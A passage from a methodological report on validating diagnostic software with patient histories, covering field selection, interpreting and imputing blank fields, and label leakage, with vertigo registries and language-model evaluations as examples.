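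The study's published specificities need recalculating before reuse because they are 100% minus the sensitivity. The published figure for functional dizziness is 57.8%, but 643 of the 720 patients without it received another diagnosis, so the specificity is 89.3%.

### What the shorter form loses

Strobl and colleagues give no accuracy for a model that uses all 98 variables, so it's hard to tell how much the cut to eight reduced accuracy. Some of the errors come from using a single tree. They cite a comparison in which the best single tree was on average about 10% less accurate than a combination of many trees. The registry also replaces blanks with a neutral value, which may have hidden some useful differences between patients.

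ONE's data suggest that a long vertigo form doesn't just repeat the same few questions in different ways. Varpa ran a principal component analysis on the 94 Helsinki fields to look for a few combined scales that capture most of the variation between patients. The three strongest scales, which mainly reflect hearing, vertigo and injury, captured only 26% of it. Some of the rest will be noise or irrelevant to the diagnosis, so this doesn't prove that a doctor needs all 94 fields, but it makes it unlikely that eight could replace them without loss.

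The most serious loss is in detecting diseases outside the seven. Strobl and colleagues acknowledge that their registry has too few patients with stroke or vestibular schwannoma. The specialists' topics included neurological symptoms, but none of the eight questions covers them, because training a tree does not select questions that mainly identify patients missing from its data. A general practitioner relying on the eight questions alone could miss a stroke. The study also left out injury at the onset of vertigo, which was important in an earlier tree built on vertigo patients.

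The short list of eight might also have been different with another sample of patients because, as the paper notes, a small change in the data can produce a different tree.

### When a more detailed form is more complete

Shorter or more general forms are not always filled in better. In *Mind the gap* (2026), Deniffel, Andreisek and colleagues studied 186 reports on pelvic MRI scans of women with known or suspected endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Radiologists' reports are not patient histories, but deciding what to put on the form is a similar problem.

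The reports came in three kinds. Of the total, 102 were free text, 24 used a general template for pelvic scans, and 60 used a template with a section for each part of the pelvis that matters in endometriosis. The team checked whether each report mentioned ten such parts. The median report covered 80% of them with the specific template, 60% with the general one and 50% in free text. Results for individual parts varied much more:

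| Part of the pelvis | Free text | General template | Endometriosis template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovaries | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ureter | 26% | 71% | 72% |
| Vagina and the space behind it | 45% | 33% | 82% |
| Ligaments behind the womb | 26% | 17% | 72% |
| Peritoneum (lining of the abdomen) | 26% | 33% | 50% |

The general template did as well as the specific one for the ureter but worse than free text for the ligaments behind the womb. This may be because people tend to stop once they have filled in a template, leaving out whatever it has no place for. However, only 24 reports used the general template, so 17% is four reports, and the overall difference between the general template and free text fell just short of statistical significance.

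Radiologists were also not assigned templates at random, so those who chose the endometriosis template may have been more interested in the disease and more thorough anyway. The team adjusted for whether each part was diseased, since radiologists mention abnormal findings more often, but this does not account for differences between radiologists. The study measured only whether a report mentioned each part, not whether the findings were correct.

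Even so, the result suggests that relevance matters more than length, and that people will fill in a detailed form if most of its questions apply to the patient. The radiologists already suspected endometriosis when they chose the template, but a patient who arrives with vertigo could have any of a dozen diseases. An intake form could therefore be specific to the complaint, but not to the disease, which hasn't been diagnosed yet.

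### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

One way around this is adaptive questioning, in which the software uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next. The CLEOS interviews in Stockholm worked this way. In *A logic-based decision support system for the diagnosis of headache disorders*, Costabile, Catalano and colleagues (2020) describe the method in more detail for their system HEAD-ASP. It covers primary headaches, which are not caused by another disease, such as migraine, and follows the criteria of the international headache classification.

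HEAD-ASP stores the diagnostic criteria as logical rules. Migraine without aura, for instance, requires at least five attacks that last 4 to 72 hours when untreated, along with other features. The software classifies each diagnosis as compatible with the patient's answers, incompatible or undecided. If the patient's headaches never last four hours, migraine without aura becomes incompatible, and the software drops any question that only mattered for that diagnosis. It also drops questions that make no sense after an earlier answer, so a patient who reports no visual disturbance isn't asked about double vision.

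To choose among the remaining questions, all of which have yes-or-no answers, the software works out how many diagnoses would be settled after a "yes" and how many after a "no". It takes the smaller number as the question's score and asks the question with the highest score:

$$q^{*}=\arg\max_{q}\,\min\big(d_{\text{yes}}(q),\,d_{\text{no}}(q)\big)$$

The form next asks the question that would settle the most diagnoses in the worst case. Suppose one question would settle 12 diagnoses after a "yes" but only 3 after a "no", and another would settle 6 after one answer and 5 after the other. The form asks the second question because it settles at least 5 diagnoses whatever the patient answers, while the first might settle only 3. The questions stop when every diagnosis is settled.

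Costabile and colleagues simulated about 7,400 interviews and analysed the roughly 3,000 that ended with at least one compatible headache diagnosis. The software has more than 150 possible questions, but on average it needed 21.4 to settle every diagnosis and 13.0 to reach the first compatible one.

These simulations used random answers, but real symptoms occur together in patterns, so interviews with patients could be shorter or longer than the simulated averages. The simulations also did not test whether patients understand the questions or whether the resulting diagnoses are right. In an adaptive form, one mistaken "no" early on can remove a whole group of later questions that a fixed form would still ask.

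Validators have to measure the completeness of an adaptive form as a share of the questions the software asked, so the record has to list those questions. A patient who answered 21 of 150 possible questions has 86% of the fields blank, although the interview may have been complete.

Answers from an adaptive interview are also harder to reuse. If someone validates a second system on the same records, they will lack answers to any questions that system needs but the first one skipped. If several systems will share a test set, every patient should get the same core questions first and adaptive ones afterwards.

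### Sparse records in language-model tests

Recent tests of language models have the same sparse fields. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) converted 1,387 written diagnostic cases into a standard record, described as having 24 slots. The printed example, a 55-year-old smoker with emphysema, has 28 fields besides the diagnosis, and 16 of them are blank. It has nothing on family history, past illnesses, medicines or allergies. The case is still easy to diagnose from his smoking, barrel-shaped chest and chest X-ray. Mohamed and colleagues explain that not every slot is informative for every case. These blanks are also more deliberate than those in a hospital file, because whoever writes a diagnostic case decides what to leave out.

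The team then had 15 language models interview simulated patients who answered from these records. Filling more fields did not reliably lead to better diagnoses. Kimi K2.5 obtained only 14% of the available information but was right most often, in 42% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 30% and was right in 25%. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians were right 48% of the time after about seven exchanges, while five models were right 27% of the time after about twelve. The models are no longer the strongest available, but the physicians' results also show that asking a few well-chosen questions can be more useful than asking many.

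More information helped when it came all at once. Kimi K2.5 was right in 72% of cases when it received the whole record. The missing fields therefore held useful facts, but the models had trouble working out which fields to ask for.

Language models can also write the forms. Ding, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *From EMR Data to Clinical Insight*, used GPT-4o to generate questionnaires from 3,000 records at a general hospital in Shanghai. The model first breaks each record into single facts with their timing, such as "cough, began 20 years ago". It then links facts when one seems to have caused another. For each disease, the software groups patients with similar chains of events and picks a typical patient from each group. The model turns these cases into questions, giving priority to the larger groups. Ding and colleagues report that their questionnaires had better coverage, relevance and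 clarity, and took less time to generate, than those written by clinical experts or by a model working directly from the records.

This could save a lot of work, but it has weaknesses as a way to decide how much to ask. Coverage, the share of facts in the records that the questionnaire includes, favors long forms, and none of the study's four measures shows how many questions patients would answer. The questions also come from what doctors wrote down, so if the records rarely mention whether chest pain spreads, as in Stockholm, the questionnaire may leave it out too. The disease-specific version is meant mainly for first-visit patients with a presumed or confirmed diagnosis, so it doesn't solve the problem of choosing a form before anyone knows the disease.

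### Choosing a core set of fields

The following procedure for choosing the fields a validation will use draws on these studies:

1. List the diagnoses the system can give, and add any dangerous ones that it must not miss. Ask specialists which answers would point towards or away from each. ONE's specialists could do this for seven of the nine Helsinki diagnoses and found the other two too complex to describe with weights and fitness values.
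2. Find the matching field in every version of the form, on paper and on screen, and compare the wording and the options. If several fields hold the same fact, keep the one that people can measure most accurately and that has the fewest blanks, as Strobl and colleagues did.
3. Calculate completeness for each diagnosis separately, and count the patients who have every chosen field. Don't rely on one cut-off for all patients. Varpa's first two studies dropped fields with more than 30% of values missing and kept 89, while the later three used 35% and kept 94, and neither figure shows whether a field is filled in for the patients who need it.
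4. Count the patients behind each answer option within each diagnosis. Where there are only a few, ask specialists whether merging neighbouring options could ever change a diagnosis. Store the original answers even after merging.
5. Remove fields a few at a time and see how sensitivity changes for each diagnosis. Do this on the patients from whom the system learned, because choosing fields by their results on the test set would make the validation look better than it should.
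6. Put questions that apply only to some patients behind a general question, such as "Do you have hearing loss?", and record whether the patient saw the follow-up.
7. Fix the list before the validation starts.

Step 5 can't show the value of a question about a disease that has few or no patients in the data, because removing the question won't change any result. Specialists have to decide whether to keep those questions, and they should keep the ones that would reveal a dangerous disease, even if the data show no benefit.

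A mostly blank field is worth keeping if it distinguishes a diagnosis that the other fields can't, or if missing that diagnosis would do serious harm. Varpa's one exception to the 35% rule was the type of hearing loss, which was missing for 52.8% of patients but is essential for recognizing sudden deafness. The evaluator should run the system with and without such a field and compare the results for that diagnosis. If the field makes a large difference, the better long-term solution is to ask every patient to whom the question applies.

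## Deciding what a blank field means

However carefully someone chooses the fields, some will stay blank, and the validator has to decide what the system receives for each of them. The right choice depends on why the field is blank. For example, ONE's field for how a hearing loss began has four possible answers: no hearing loss, a sudden start, a start over several months and a start over several years. More than half of the Helsinki patients have a blank there, which could mean any of four things:

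| Meaning of the blank | How it could arise | What the system should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | The patient filled in the paper questionnaire, which lacked this question | A blank, unless someone can still ask |
| Asked and negative | A doctor asked, the patient reported normal hearing, and the doctor wrote nothing | "No hearing loss" |
| Unknown | The patient has a hearing loss but can't remember how it began | "Unknown", since asking again won't help |
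| Not applicable | The patient had already reported normal hearing in another field | "No hearing loss", copied from the other field |

Varpa gives "not applicable" as one likely reason for a blank field, and software can often fill in these blanks automatically. Blanks left for other reasons look identical in a stored table unless the form recorded which questions the patient saw and offered "don't know" as an answer.

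Ford and colleagues point out that a blank for blood pressure is clearly missing data, because everyone has a blood pressure. A record with no diagnosis of depression is ambiguous, but researchers generally treat such patients as not having depression.

Assuming that a blank field means "no" can fail for symptoms, as it did for high blood pressure in Stockholm. In the smaller comparison there, 144 records had no entry about sweating, but at least 36 of these patients reported it on the tablet, according to the counts in Zakim and colleagues.

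Some software keeps "unknown" separate from "normal". Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Diagnostic Reasoning Method for Benign Paroxysmal Positional Vertigo*, describe a system that tells apart the subtypes of that disease. A subtype stays in consideration as long as it can explain all the abnormal findings, so a missing test doesn't count against it. The system agreed with specialists on all 75 test cases, but the team had picked these from thousands as typical examples. The paper doesn't always keep "unknown" and "normal" separate. For one patient it lists 11 findings and describes the rest as "normal or unknown", so a reader can't tell how much information was missing.

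### Whether blanks fall at random

Statisticians classify blanks by what makes them occur. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, use the three standard kinds:

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a blank depends on nothing about the patient. For example, a laboratory drops a tube of blood.
- **Missing at random:** the chance depends only on things that the record contains. Ford and colleagues cite research in which body mass index was missing for between a third and two thirds of patients, with fewer gaps in later years. If only the year mattered, these blanks would be missing at random, because the year is on record.
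- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on something that the record doesn't contain, often the missing value itself. For example, people who drink heavily may skip a question about alcohol.

Whether a blank counts as missing at random can depend on whether the diagnosis is known. In the Helsinki set, the field for how a hearing loss began is blank mainly for patients who have something other than sudden deafness. A researcher with the stored records can account for each patient's diagnosis, so the blanks may count as missing at random. A doctor with a new patient doesn't know the diagnosis, so for the doctor they are missing not at random.

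If blanks are missing completely at random, dropping the patients who have them shrinks the test set but leaves the result right on average. Zakim and colleagues wrote that the gaps in the Stockholm doctors' electronic health records (EHRs) were "distributed randomly across all EHRs and all data elements". But gaps can turn up in every record and every field and still depend on the patient's condition. In the larger Stockholm comparison, a blank for diabetes nearly always meant "no", while about 18% of the patients with an entry reported having the disease, so those blanks were clearly not random.

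The strongest evidence that fields are not left blank at random comes from laboratory tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common tests in all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year. For 233 of the tests, having an order for the test, whatever the result, was associated with the patient's odds of being alive three years later. The researchers also compared the timing of orders with the results for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor of survival for 118 of them. This makes sense because a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is usually worried about the patient. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study at a university hospital, also describes doctors testing more often as the disease gets worse, and often because they suspect something.

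These studies are about tests, and asking a history question costs much less than a scan, so the effect may be weaker for histories, but it probably exists for them too. Ford and colleagues cite a review in which items such as blood pressure and smoking status were missing for up to 38–51% of patients, but were missing less often where they mattered for care, as in people at high risk of heart disease.

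A validator can check whether blanks are missing completely at random by comparing the diagnoses of patients with and without a blank in each field. If the diagnoses differ, the blanks are not missing completely at random. The records alone can't show whether blanks are missing at random or not at random, because that depends on the values nobody recorded. A second source, such as the tablet in Stockholm, can help.

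### One set of records, several sensitivities

Suppose a simple system gives the diagnosis of benign positional vertigo whenever turning in bed sets off the patient's attacks. An invented test set has 50 patients with the disease and 150 without it:

| Does turning in bed set off attacks? | Yes | No | Blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has benign positional vertigo | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Has something else | 15 | 105 | 30 | 150 |

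The validator can treat the 45 blanks in several ways:

| Treatment of blanks | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop patients with a blank | 30 of 35 (86%) | 105 of 120 (88%) |
| Count a blank as "no" | 30 of 50 (60%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| Count a blank as "yes" | 45 of 50 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) |
| Fill blanks at random, with "yes" as often as among patients who answered | about 69% | about 84% |

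In the last row, 45 of the 155 patients who answered said "yes", so the validator fills each blank with "yes" with a probability of 29%. The validator repeats this several times and averages the results.

The patients and the system are the same in every row, yet sensitivity ranges from 60% to 90%. Positive predictive value is 30 of 45 (67%) in each of the first two rows, so it would not distinguish them.

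Each of these figures can be right, depending on how the clinic handles blanks and why patients leave them. If the clinic's software reads a blank as "no", the system will find 60% of such patients. If the clinic makes sure that everyone answers, the system could find 86%, but only if the patients who left the question blank would have answered like the others. If they skipped it because turning in bed has no effect on them, it would still find 60%.

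### What each treatment does

**Dropping incomplete patients** changes who is in the test set. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic, using the scale anaesthetists use to grade general health. Seriously ill patients (class 4) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). Keeping only patients with plenty of data will therefore tend to select the sicker ones. This could raise or lower the measured accuracy, since severe disease may be easier to recognize but often comes with other illnesses that complicate diagnosis.

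Some selection may still be necessary when records are poor. In *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011) compared pneumonia records with a carefully checked version of the same data. Errors in a minority of cases shifted the death rate substantially, and narrowing the group of patients improved the result. But they warn that a much narrower group might have its own hard-to-estimate biases.

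The Munich registry in effect counts a blank as "no" by filling it with a neutral value. Strobl and colleagues explain that doctors don't do tests they consider unnecessary or report symptoms that seem irrelevant, so the missing result would probably have been normal. This assumption is reasonable in a specialist clinic where doctors ask about everything important, but less so where they are rushed.

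The rule can favour or count against the same diagnosis, depending on which answer is missing. One route to benign positional vertigo in the Munich tree requires that turning in bed sets off attacks and that the patient has no hearing problems. If the neutral value is "no" for both questions, a blank for hearing problems moves a patient towards the diagnosis, and a blank for turning in bed moves them away from it.

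Counting blanks as "no" also leads a system that learns from the records to underestimate how strongly conditions go together. In an invented example from Ford and colleagues, 60% of people with condition B also have condition A. Doctors record A for only 60% of those who have it and B for 85%, and they occasionally record each one by mistake. As a result, only 33% of patients with a record of B also have a record of A.

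Counting blanks as "no" is most dangerous in a system that requires certain symptoms for a diagnosis, because it would rule out diseases when nobody had asked about those symptoms. Early versions of ONE marked some symptoms as necessary for a disease and ruled the disease out if the patient lacked one. Varpa reports that this could reject the correct diagnosis, especially for benign positional vertigo and vestibular neuritis (inflammation of the balance nerve), so the developers stopped using these requirements for diagnosis.

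**Single imputation** fills each blank with one estimated value. The simplest version uses the average or the most common answer. This is easy in a clinic, but it makes patients look more alike than they are. In the Helsinki set, a third of the patients have Menière's disease, so the most common answer in a field may be typical of that disease. Using that answer to fill a blank for a patient with a rare disease can make them look more like someone with Menière's disease. Regression imputation does better by predicting each missing value from the patient's other answers, but it still treats the prediction as fact.

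**Multiple imputation** creates several complete copies of the test set, filling the blanks with different plausible values in each. The validator runs the system on each copy and combines the results. The spread between copies shows how much uncertainty the blanks add, which filling each blank only once would hide. In its usual form, the method assumes that blanks are missing at random, and it estimates how the system would do if nothing were missing, rather than how it will do on patients with blanks.

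**A separate "missing" marker** treats a blank as a possible answer. This lets a system learn that, for example, patients without a hearing test rarely have a tumour on the balance nerve. The pattern depends on which patients doctors choose to test, so it may not hold in a hospital that tests everyone. A related approach builds a separate model for every combination of filled and blank fields. The number of models doubles with each field, so eight fields need 256 and ONE's 94 fields would need about 2 × 10²⁸, far more than any set of patients could provide enough data for.

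**ONE's own method** leaves blank fields out of the score. This sounds neutral, but it has the same effect as filling the blank with an answer that fits the disease exactly as well as the patient's other answers do on average. To see this, suppose that the answered fields have a total weight *W* and give a score *S*, and that the blank field has weight *w*. If the blank had a fitness value of *S*, the new score would be

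$$\frac{W S + w S}{W + w} = S$$

For each disease separately, the software treats a blank as an answer whose fitness equals the patient's score for that disease. If a patient scores 0.59 for benign positional vertigo and 0.80 for Menière's disease, the same blank counts as an answer with fitness 0.59 for the first and 0.80 for the second. There may be no real answer with both values.

The lowest and highest possible scores partly make up for this. ONE ranks diseases by score and breaks ties by putting the disease with the narrower range first. The range therefore rarely changes the first suggestion, but a validator can use it to judge how secure that suggestion is. For example, suppose benign positional vertigo scores 0.59 with a range of 0.36 to 0.76, and Menière's disease scores 0.55 with a range of 0.50 to 0.58. Benign positional vertigo ranks first, but the missing answers could reverse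 the order.

A validation could count the correct first suggestions that are certain to stay first however the blanks are filled, because the lowest possible score for the correct disease is above the highest possible score for every other disease. This test is strict because it assumes the worst answers for the correct disease and the best answers for each other disease, even though a single answer often can't be both. When a patient has only one or two important blanks, a validator can get a more accurate count by trying every possible answer.

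### Treating blanks as the system will in use

The main rule is that a validation should handle blanks the way the system will when doctors use it, because the validation is meant to predict how often the system will be right in practice. As the vertigo example shows, treating blanks differently can change that estimate by 30 percentage points.

Tsvetanova and colleagues tested this with simulated patients. Each patient had two predictors, one of which was blank for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The team created 600 scenarios by varying the reasons for the blanks and other conditions. They built each model on 100,000 patients and validated it on another 100,000. They then compared performance at validation with performance when blanks were handled as planned for actual use.

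If the system would accept blanks in use, validation gave consistently accurate results only when it handled them the same way. Validating with multiple imputation when blanks would be filled with average values in practice, a common combination in published studies, gave a biased estimate. The size of the error depended mainly on how the validators handled blanks and much less on how the original developers had. Someone validating another team's system should therefore handle blanks the way the clinic plans to, even if the developers did something else.

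The study's finding that matching treatments give no error is true by definition, because the team measured error as the difference from the result under the planned treatment. The useful finding is how often the other combinations failed. The simulations used only two predictors and no machine-learning models.

In practice, similar ways of handling blank fields can give close enough results. One study covered 6,600 lung surgery patients, of whom 204 died within 90 days. One lung test was blank for 18% of the patients. Regression imputation and multiple imputation generally gave similar results, while filling in average values, dropping patients and using separate models gave results that differed more. All fields with more than 20% of values missing had been removed before the researchers received the data, so the differences may be larger in less complete records.

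If a system can't run with blanks, the validation should instead estimate how it performs on patients with complete information. Carnisel, an early vertigo system, needed complete information to work, according to Varpa. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend using complete records or multiple imputation that includes the known outcome. Such imputation is possible only in a study, because nobody knows the outcome when a patient arrives. However, no method recovered the right figure when the chance of a value being missing depended on the value itself. In that case, the only reliable solution is to collect the missing answers.

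QRISK is a widely used tool that estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, its developers built it for patients with complete data, but in use it fills gaps with average or most common values so that it can give a result for everyone. They suggest that such a tool should ideally have two separately validated versions, one for patients with complete data and one for patients with incomplete data.

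Handling blanks the same way in testing and in use is not enough if the blanks will be different. A test set from old paper forms may have blanks in 30% of the important fields, while a new tablet form may leave only 5% blank. The reasons for blanks may also change, since a tablet can require an answer that a busy doctor could skip on paper. The validator should therefore compare the share of blanks in each field of the test set with the share in a sample from the clinic where the system will run. If the shares differ a lot, the result applies only to the old forms.

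The rule also applies to language models, although it is harder to see how they treat blanks. A record can leave out an empty field, show it with nothing after it, or mark it "not recorded", and the model may respond differently to each. The validation should present blanks the same way the clinic's software does.

### How much incomplete histories reduce accuracy

An older vertigo study suggests that a system can cope fairly well with missing data. Varpa describes software from the same group as Dong and colleagues' system, covering 22 vertigo diseases. On 60 patients, its accuracy was 88.3% with complete data and 81.7% with incomplete data.

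That is 53 patients against 49, a difference of four. Even if those four were the only patients whose result changed, and all changed for the worse, such a result would occur by chance about one time in eight if gaps had no effect. The study is too small to show whether gaps do harm.

The doctors who diagnosed the same cases seemed to lose more accuracy. Their accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 88.3% with complete data and from 53.3% to 73.3% with incomplete data. At the lower end, that is 10 fewer patients diagnosed correctly, instead of four.

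Language models can lose much more when most of the information is missing. Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, used 469 written cases from three collections, one of them the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). First they gave the model, Llama 3.3 70B, the whole case as text. Then they masked everything except the patient's basic details, such as age and sex, and the main symptom. The share of correct first diagnoses fell sharply, and follow-up questions recovered much of the loss:

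| Cases | Whole case | Almost everything masked | Masked, with simple follow-up questions | Masked, with MedClarify's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM (170) | 36.8% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% |
| MediQ (129) | 50.4% | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% |
| MedQA (170) | 49.9% | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% |

With simple follow-up questions, the model asked whatever might rule out a diagnosis on its list. MedClarify instead lists five possible diagnoses, drafts several questions, and has the model predict how the list would change after a "yes" or a "no" to each. It then asks the question that should narrow the list most, with some preference for questions that separate unrelated diseases. It stops after ten questions or when it is confident enough.

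On the NEJM cases, its questions recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and simple questions recovered about two thirds. But recovery was easier in this test than it would be in a clinic, because a second language model played the patient and had the whole case, including laboratory and scan results. It could answer questions that a real patient can't, such as one printed example in which the software asks for the result of a specialized blood test. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated patients gave clear answers, while real patients are often unsure or contradict themselves.

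Accuracy also depends on which type of information is missing. When the team masked one category at a time, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without scans, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. In written cases, a laboratory result often nearly reveals the diagnosis, so these figures probably understate how much the history matters for patients who haven't been tested yet. A validator should mask the fields that are usually blank in the clinic, about as often as they are blank there.

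The model is also old. GPT-5.1 gained less from MedClarify's way of choosing questions, which raised its accuracy on the MediQ cases from 48.1% with simple questions to 50.4%. Newer models may already ask better questions on their own, but they still need answers to those questions.

Stored records are a poor test for a system that asks questions, because they contain no answer when it asks about something nobody recorded. Testing on them will therefore underestimate how well the system could do with a patient who can reply, while testing on complete written cases will overestimate it if the simulated patient knows everything. The evaluator can reduce the overestimate by having the simulated patient answer only what real patients usually know and say "I don't know" to the rest.

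The system should then keep those "I don't know" answers. MedClarify leaves them out when it updates the patient's case, so a question the patient couldn't answer looks the same as one nobody asked. A doctor who reads the case later might ask the patient again, or assume that the answer was "no".

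## Finding fields that reveal the diagnosis

A record can also reveal what the doctor suspected. A doctor who suspects sudden deafness will ask how the hearing loss began and write down the answer, while a doctor who suspects something else may never ask. A system tested on those records gets clues to what the doctor suspected along with the patient's answers. In a clinic, it would often have to work before anyone suspected a diagnosis, so the test makes it look better than it is.

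Label leakage occurs when the test record contains information that reveals the reference diagnosis and would be unavailable in real use. It can greatly inflate a model's score. *LeakBench* (2026), a set of tasks for auditing AI agents that build clinical models, cites a model whose score rose from 0.242 with variables known on admission to 0.444 when leaking variables were added. The score is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.

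### Blanks that depend on the diagnosis

In the Helsinki data, the field for how a hearing loss began is blank mainly for patients without sudden deafness. The original paper form did not include this question, so someone must have entered the existing answers separately, perhaps after forming a view of the diagnosis.

The appendix of Varpa's dissertation gives the share of blanks for each diagnosis. This table shows it for that field and two others:

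| Diagnosis (patients) | How hearing loss began | Alcohol use | Hearing at 4,000 Hz, right ear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibular schwannoma (131) | 87.8% | 68.7% | 84.7% |
| Vestibular neuritis (157) | 62.4% | 3.2% | 23.6% |
| Menière's disease (350) | 58.6% | 3.4% | 28.0% |
| Benign positional vertigo (173) | 54.3% | 0.6% | 17.9% |
| Traumatic vertigo (73) | 34.2% | 4.1% | 20.5% |
| Sudden deafness (47) | 14.9% | 2.1% | 19.1% |
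| Central lesion (24) | 4.2% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Vestibulopathy (55) | 1.8% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Benign recurrent vertigo (20) | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Based on these shares, sudden deafness is about six times as common among patients whose hearing-loss field is filled (8.3%) as among those whose field is blank (1.3%). But a filled field isn't specific to sudden deafness, because the last three diagnoses have even fewer blanks. The first Helsinki collection, of 564 patients, covered only the other six diagnoses, so the last three may come mostly from later years, when staff had perhaps started entering every answer in the software. If so, whether the field is blank depends on the date as well as the diagnosis.

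Alcohol use is a clearer case. It is blank for 90 of the 131 patients with vestibular schwannoma and for only 22 of the other 899. A rule that diagnoses a schwannoma whenever this field is blank would have a sensitivity of 69% and a positive predictive value of 80%. ONE, with equal weights and fitness values learned from the data, found 65.6% of these patients. Varpa doesn't explain the missing values, but the schwannoma patients may have filled in a different version of the form.

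The hearing results show even more clearly that some blanks give no information about the patient. Doctors clearly tested the hearing of nearly all the schwannoma patients, because the result at 2,000 Hz in the right ear is blank for only 2.3% of them. Yet the result at 4,000 Hz is blank for 84.7%. A system that treats "missing" as an answer could learn that a missing high-pitched result points to a tumour. ONE leaves blanks out of its score, so it can't use this pattern directly.

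Administrative fields can reveal the diagnosis in the same way. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a data set whose patients with and without a disease mostly come from separate sources. If someone numbers the patients one source after the other, a model can learn to predict the disease from the patient number. In the Helsinki set, a date or patient number that identified the first collection would rule out three of the nine diagnoses.

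### Filling blanks with the help of the diagnosis

For the methods that need complete rows, Varpa filled each blank with a value calculated from patients with the same diagnosis, using the most common value for yes-or-no fields and other unordered categories and the median for the rest. Varpa did this before splitting the patients into training and test groups.

Here is an invented patient who has sudden deafness but no entry for how the hearing loss began:

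| | Frequency of attacks | How hearing loss began | Reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | weekly | | sudden deafness |
| After filling | weekly | suddenly | sudden deafness |
| After filling, if the diagnosis had been Menière's disease | weekly | over several months | Menière's disease |

The evaluator hides the diagnosis in the last column before the test, but by then the third column reveals it. The patient never reported a sudden start, and the third column contains "suddenly" only because of the diagnosis. In the Helsinki set, every patient with sudden deafness who has a value in this field has "suddenly", so filling in the blanks gave the other seven the same value.

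The effect is strongest for methods that look for similar past patients. Of the 131 patients with a schwannoma, 111 had no result at 4,000 Hz in the right ear, and filling in the blanks gave them all the same value. A test patient from this group would match most of the schwannoma patients in the training data exactly on that field. Nine fields are blank for more than two thirds of the schwannoma patients, and no field is blank for that many patients with any other diagnosis.

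Only one of the dissertation's five studies, the 2011 study that split the nine-way choice into a series of two-way choices, tested its classifiers on the filled data. Its best accuracy, 82.4%, is the highest in the dissertation for all nine diagnoses. The 75.0% and 60.2% quoted earlier for the Helsinki set come from a 2008 study that left the blanks unfilled. A third study used the filled data only to calculate weights, and its best accuracy for nine diagnoses was 73.3%. A fourth, on genetic algorithms, started from those weights. Both studies kept the blanks in the test records, so the diagnosis was unlikely to leak to the classifier through filled values.

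Two of the results can be compared fairly directly. In both, Varpa used the five most similar patients to decide, for each diagnosis in turn, whether a new patient had it, and used the same ten groups of patients for cross-validation. With the blanks left in and all fields weighted equally, accuracy was about 70% (the dissertation puts it 3.2 points below 73.3%). With the blanks filled, it was 78.8%. Sensitivity for schwannoma was 60.0% in the best version of this method with blanks and 90.2% with filled data, although the weights also differed.

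Leakage doesn't account for all of the almost nine-point difference. Filling in the training patients' blanks by diagnosis is possible in practice, since their diagnoses are known, and it may have helped. But nobody could fill in a new patient's blanks this way. Varpa warns that results on filled and unfilled data are not directly comparable, so the gap between 82.4% and ONE's 62.2% is not evidence of a better method.

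This is compatible with the advice from Tsvetanova and colleagues to include the known outcome in multiple imputation when a validation estimates performance on complete records, because multiple imputation preserves the spread of the values. Suppose 60% of patients with a disease have a certain symptom. Multiple imputation would give the symptom to about 60% of those with a blank, while filling with the most common value would give it to all of them, making patients with incomplete records look more like textbook cases.

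Input fields can also reveal the diagnosis because they define it. *Label leakage unmasked* describes public data sets for autism screening in which the label comes from a questionnaire score. Many published models take the questionnaire items as input, so they only have to learn the scoring rule. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a similar effect for kidney disease. Models were right for 92.5% to 97.5% of patients without leaking fields, and for 98.75% to 100% with the measurements that define the disease. Clinics may well have these measurements, but a doctor could then apply the definition without a model.

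### Text written with later knowledge

Written notes are harder to check than fields because one sentence can reveal the answer. The most obvious leaks come from documents written at the end of a hospital stay. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that hospitals finalize diagnostic codes only after discharge, yet researchers have used them to predict outcomes of the same stay. Some codes nearly state the outcome, such as a code for brain death in a model that predicts death. Many of these studies use MIMIC, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, although its documentation warns against using the codes this way.

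Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, took more care with the same source. For each emergency admission, their system, Decision2Care, chooses examinations and tests from a list one at a time, then names a diagnosis. They began with 873 admissions covering 12 diseases and kept the 548 whose history did not reveal the diagnosis. They excluded two more for technical reasons, leaving 546. They also masked the disease name in test reports and withheld the triage note, because it can include the diagnosis given by a hospital that transferred the patient.

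The histories of 164 of the 546 patients (30%) still included events from the emergency department, such as what the staff had already done. A patient could not have reported these events on arrival. They may show what the doctors suspected without naming it.

In this case the remaining information seems to have done little harm. Of the 546 admissions, 437 came from an existing benchmark covering seven of the diseases, and 321 of these had no emergency events in the history. After the team adjusted both groups to the same mix of diseases, Decision2Care's accuracy was 84.6% on the 321 and on all 437. Bao and colleagues don't report this check for the 109 admissions with the other five diseases. By subtraction, 48 of those had emergency events in the history, or 44%, compared with 27% in the benchmark.

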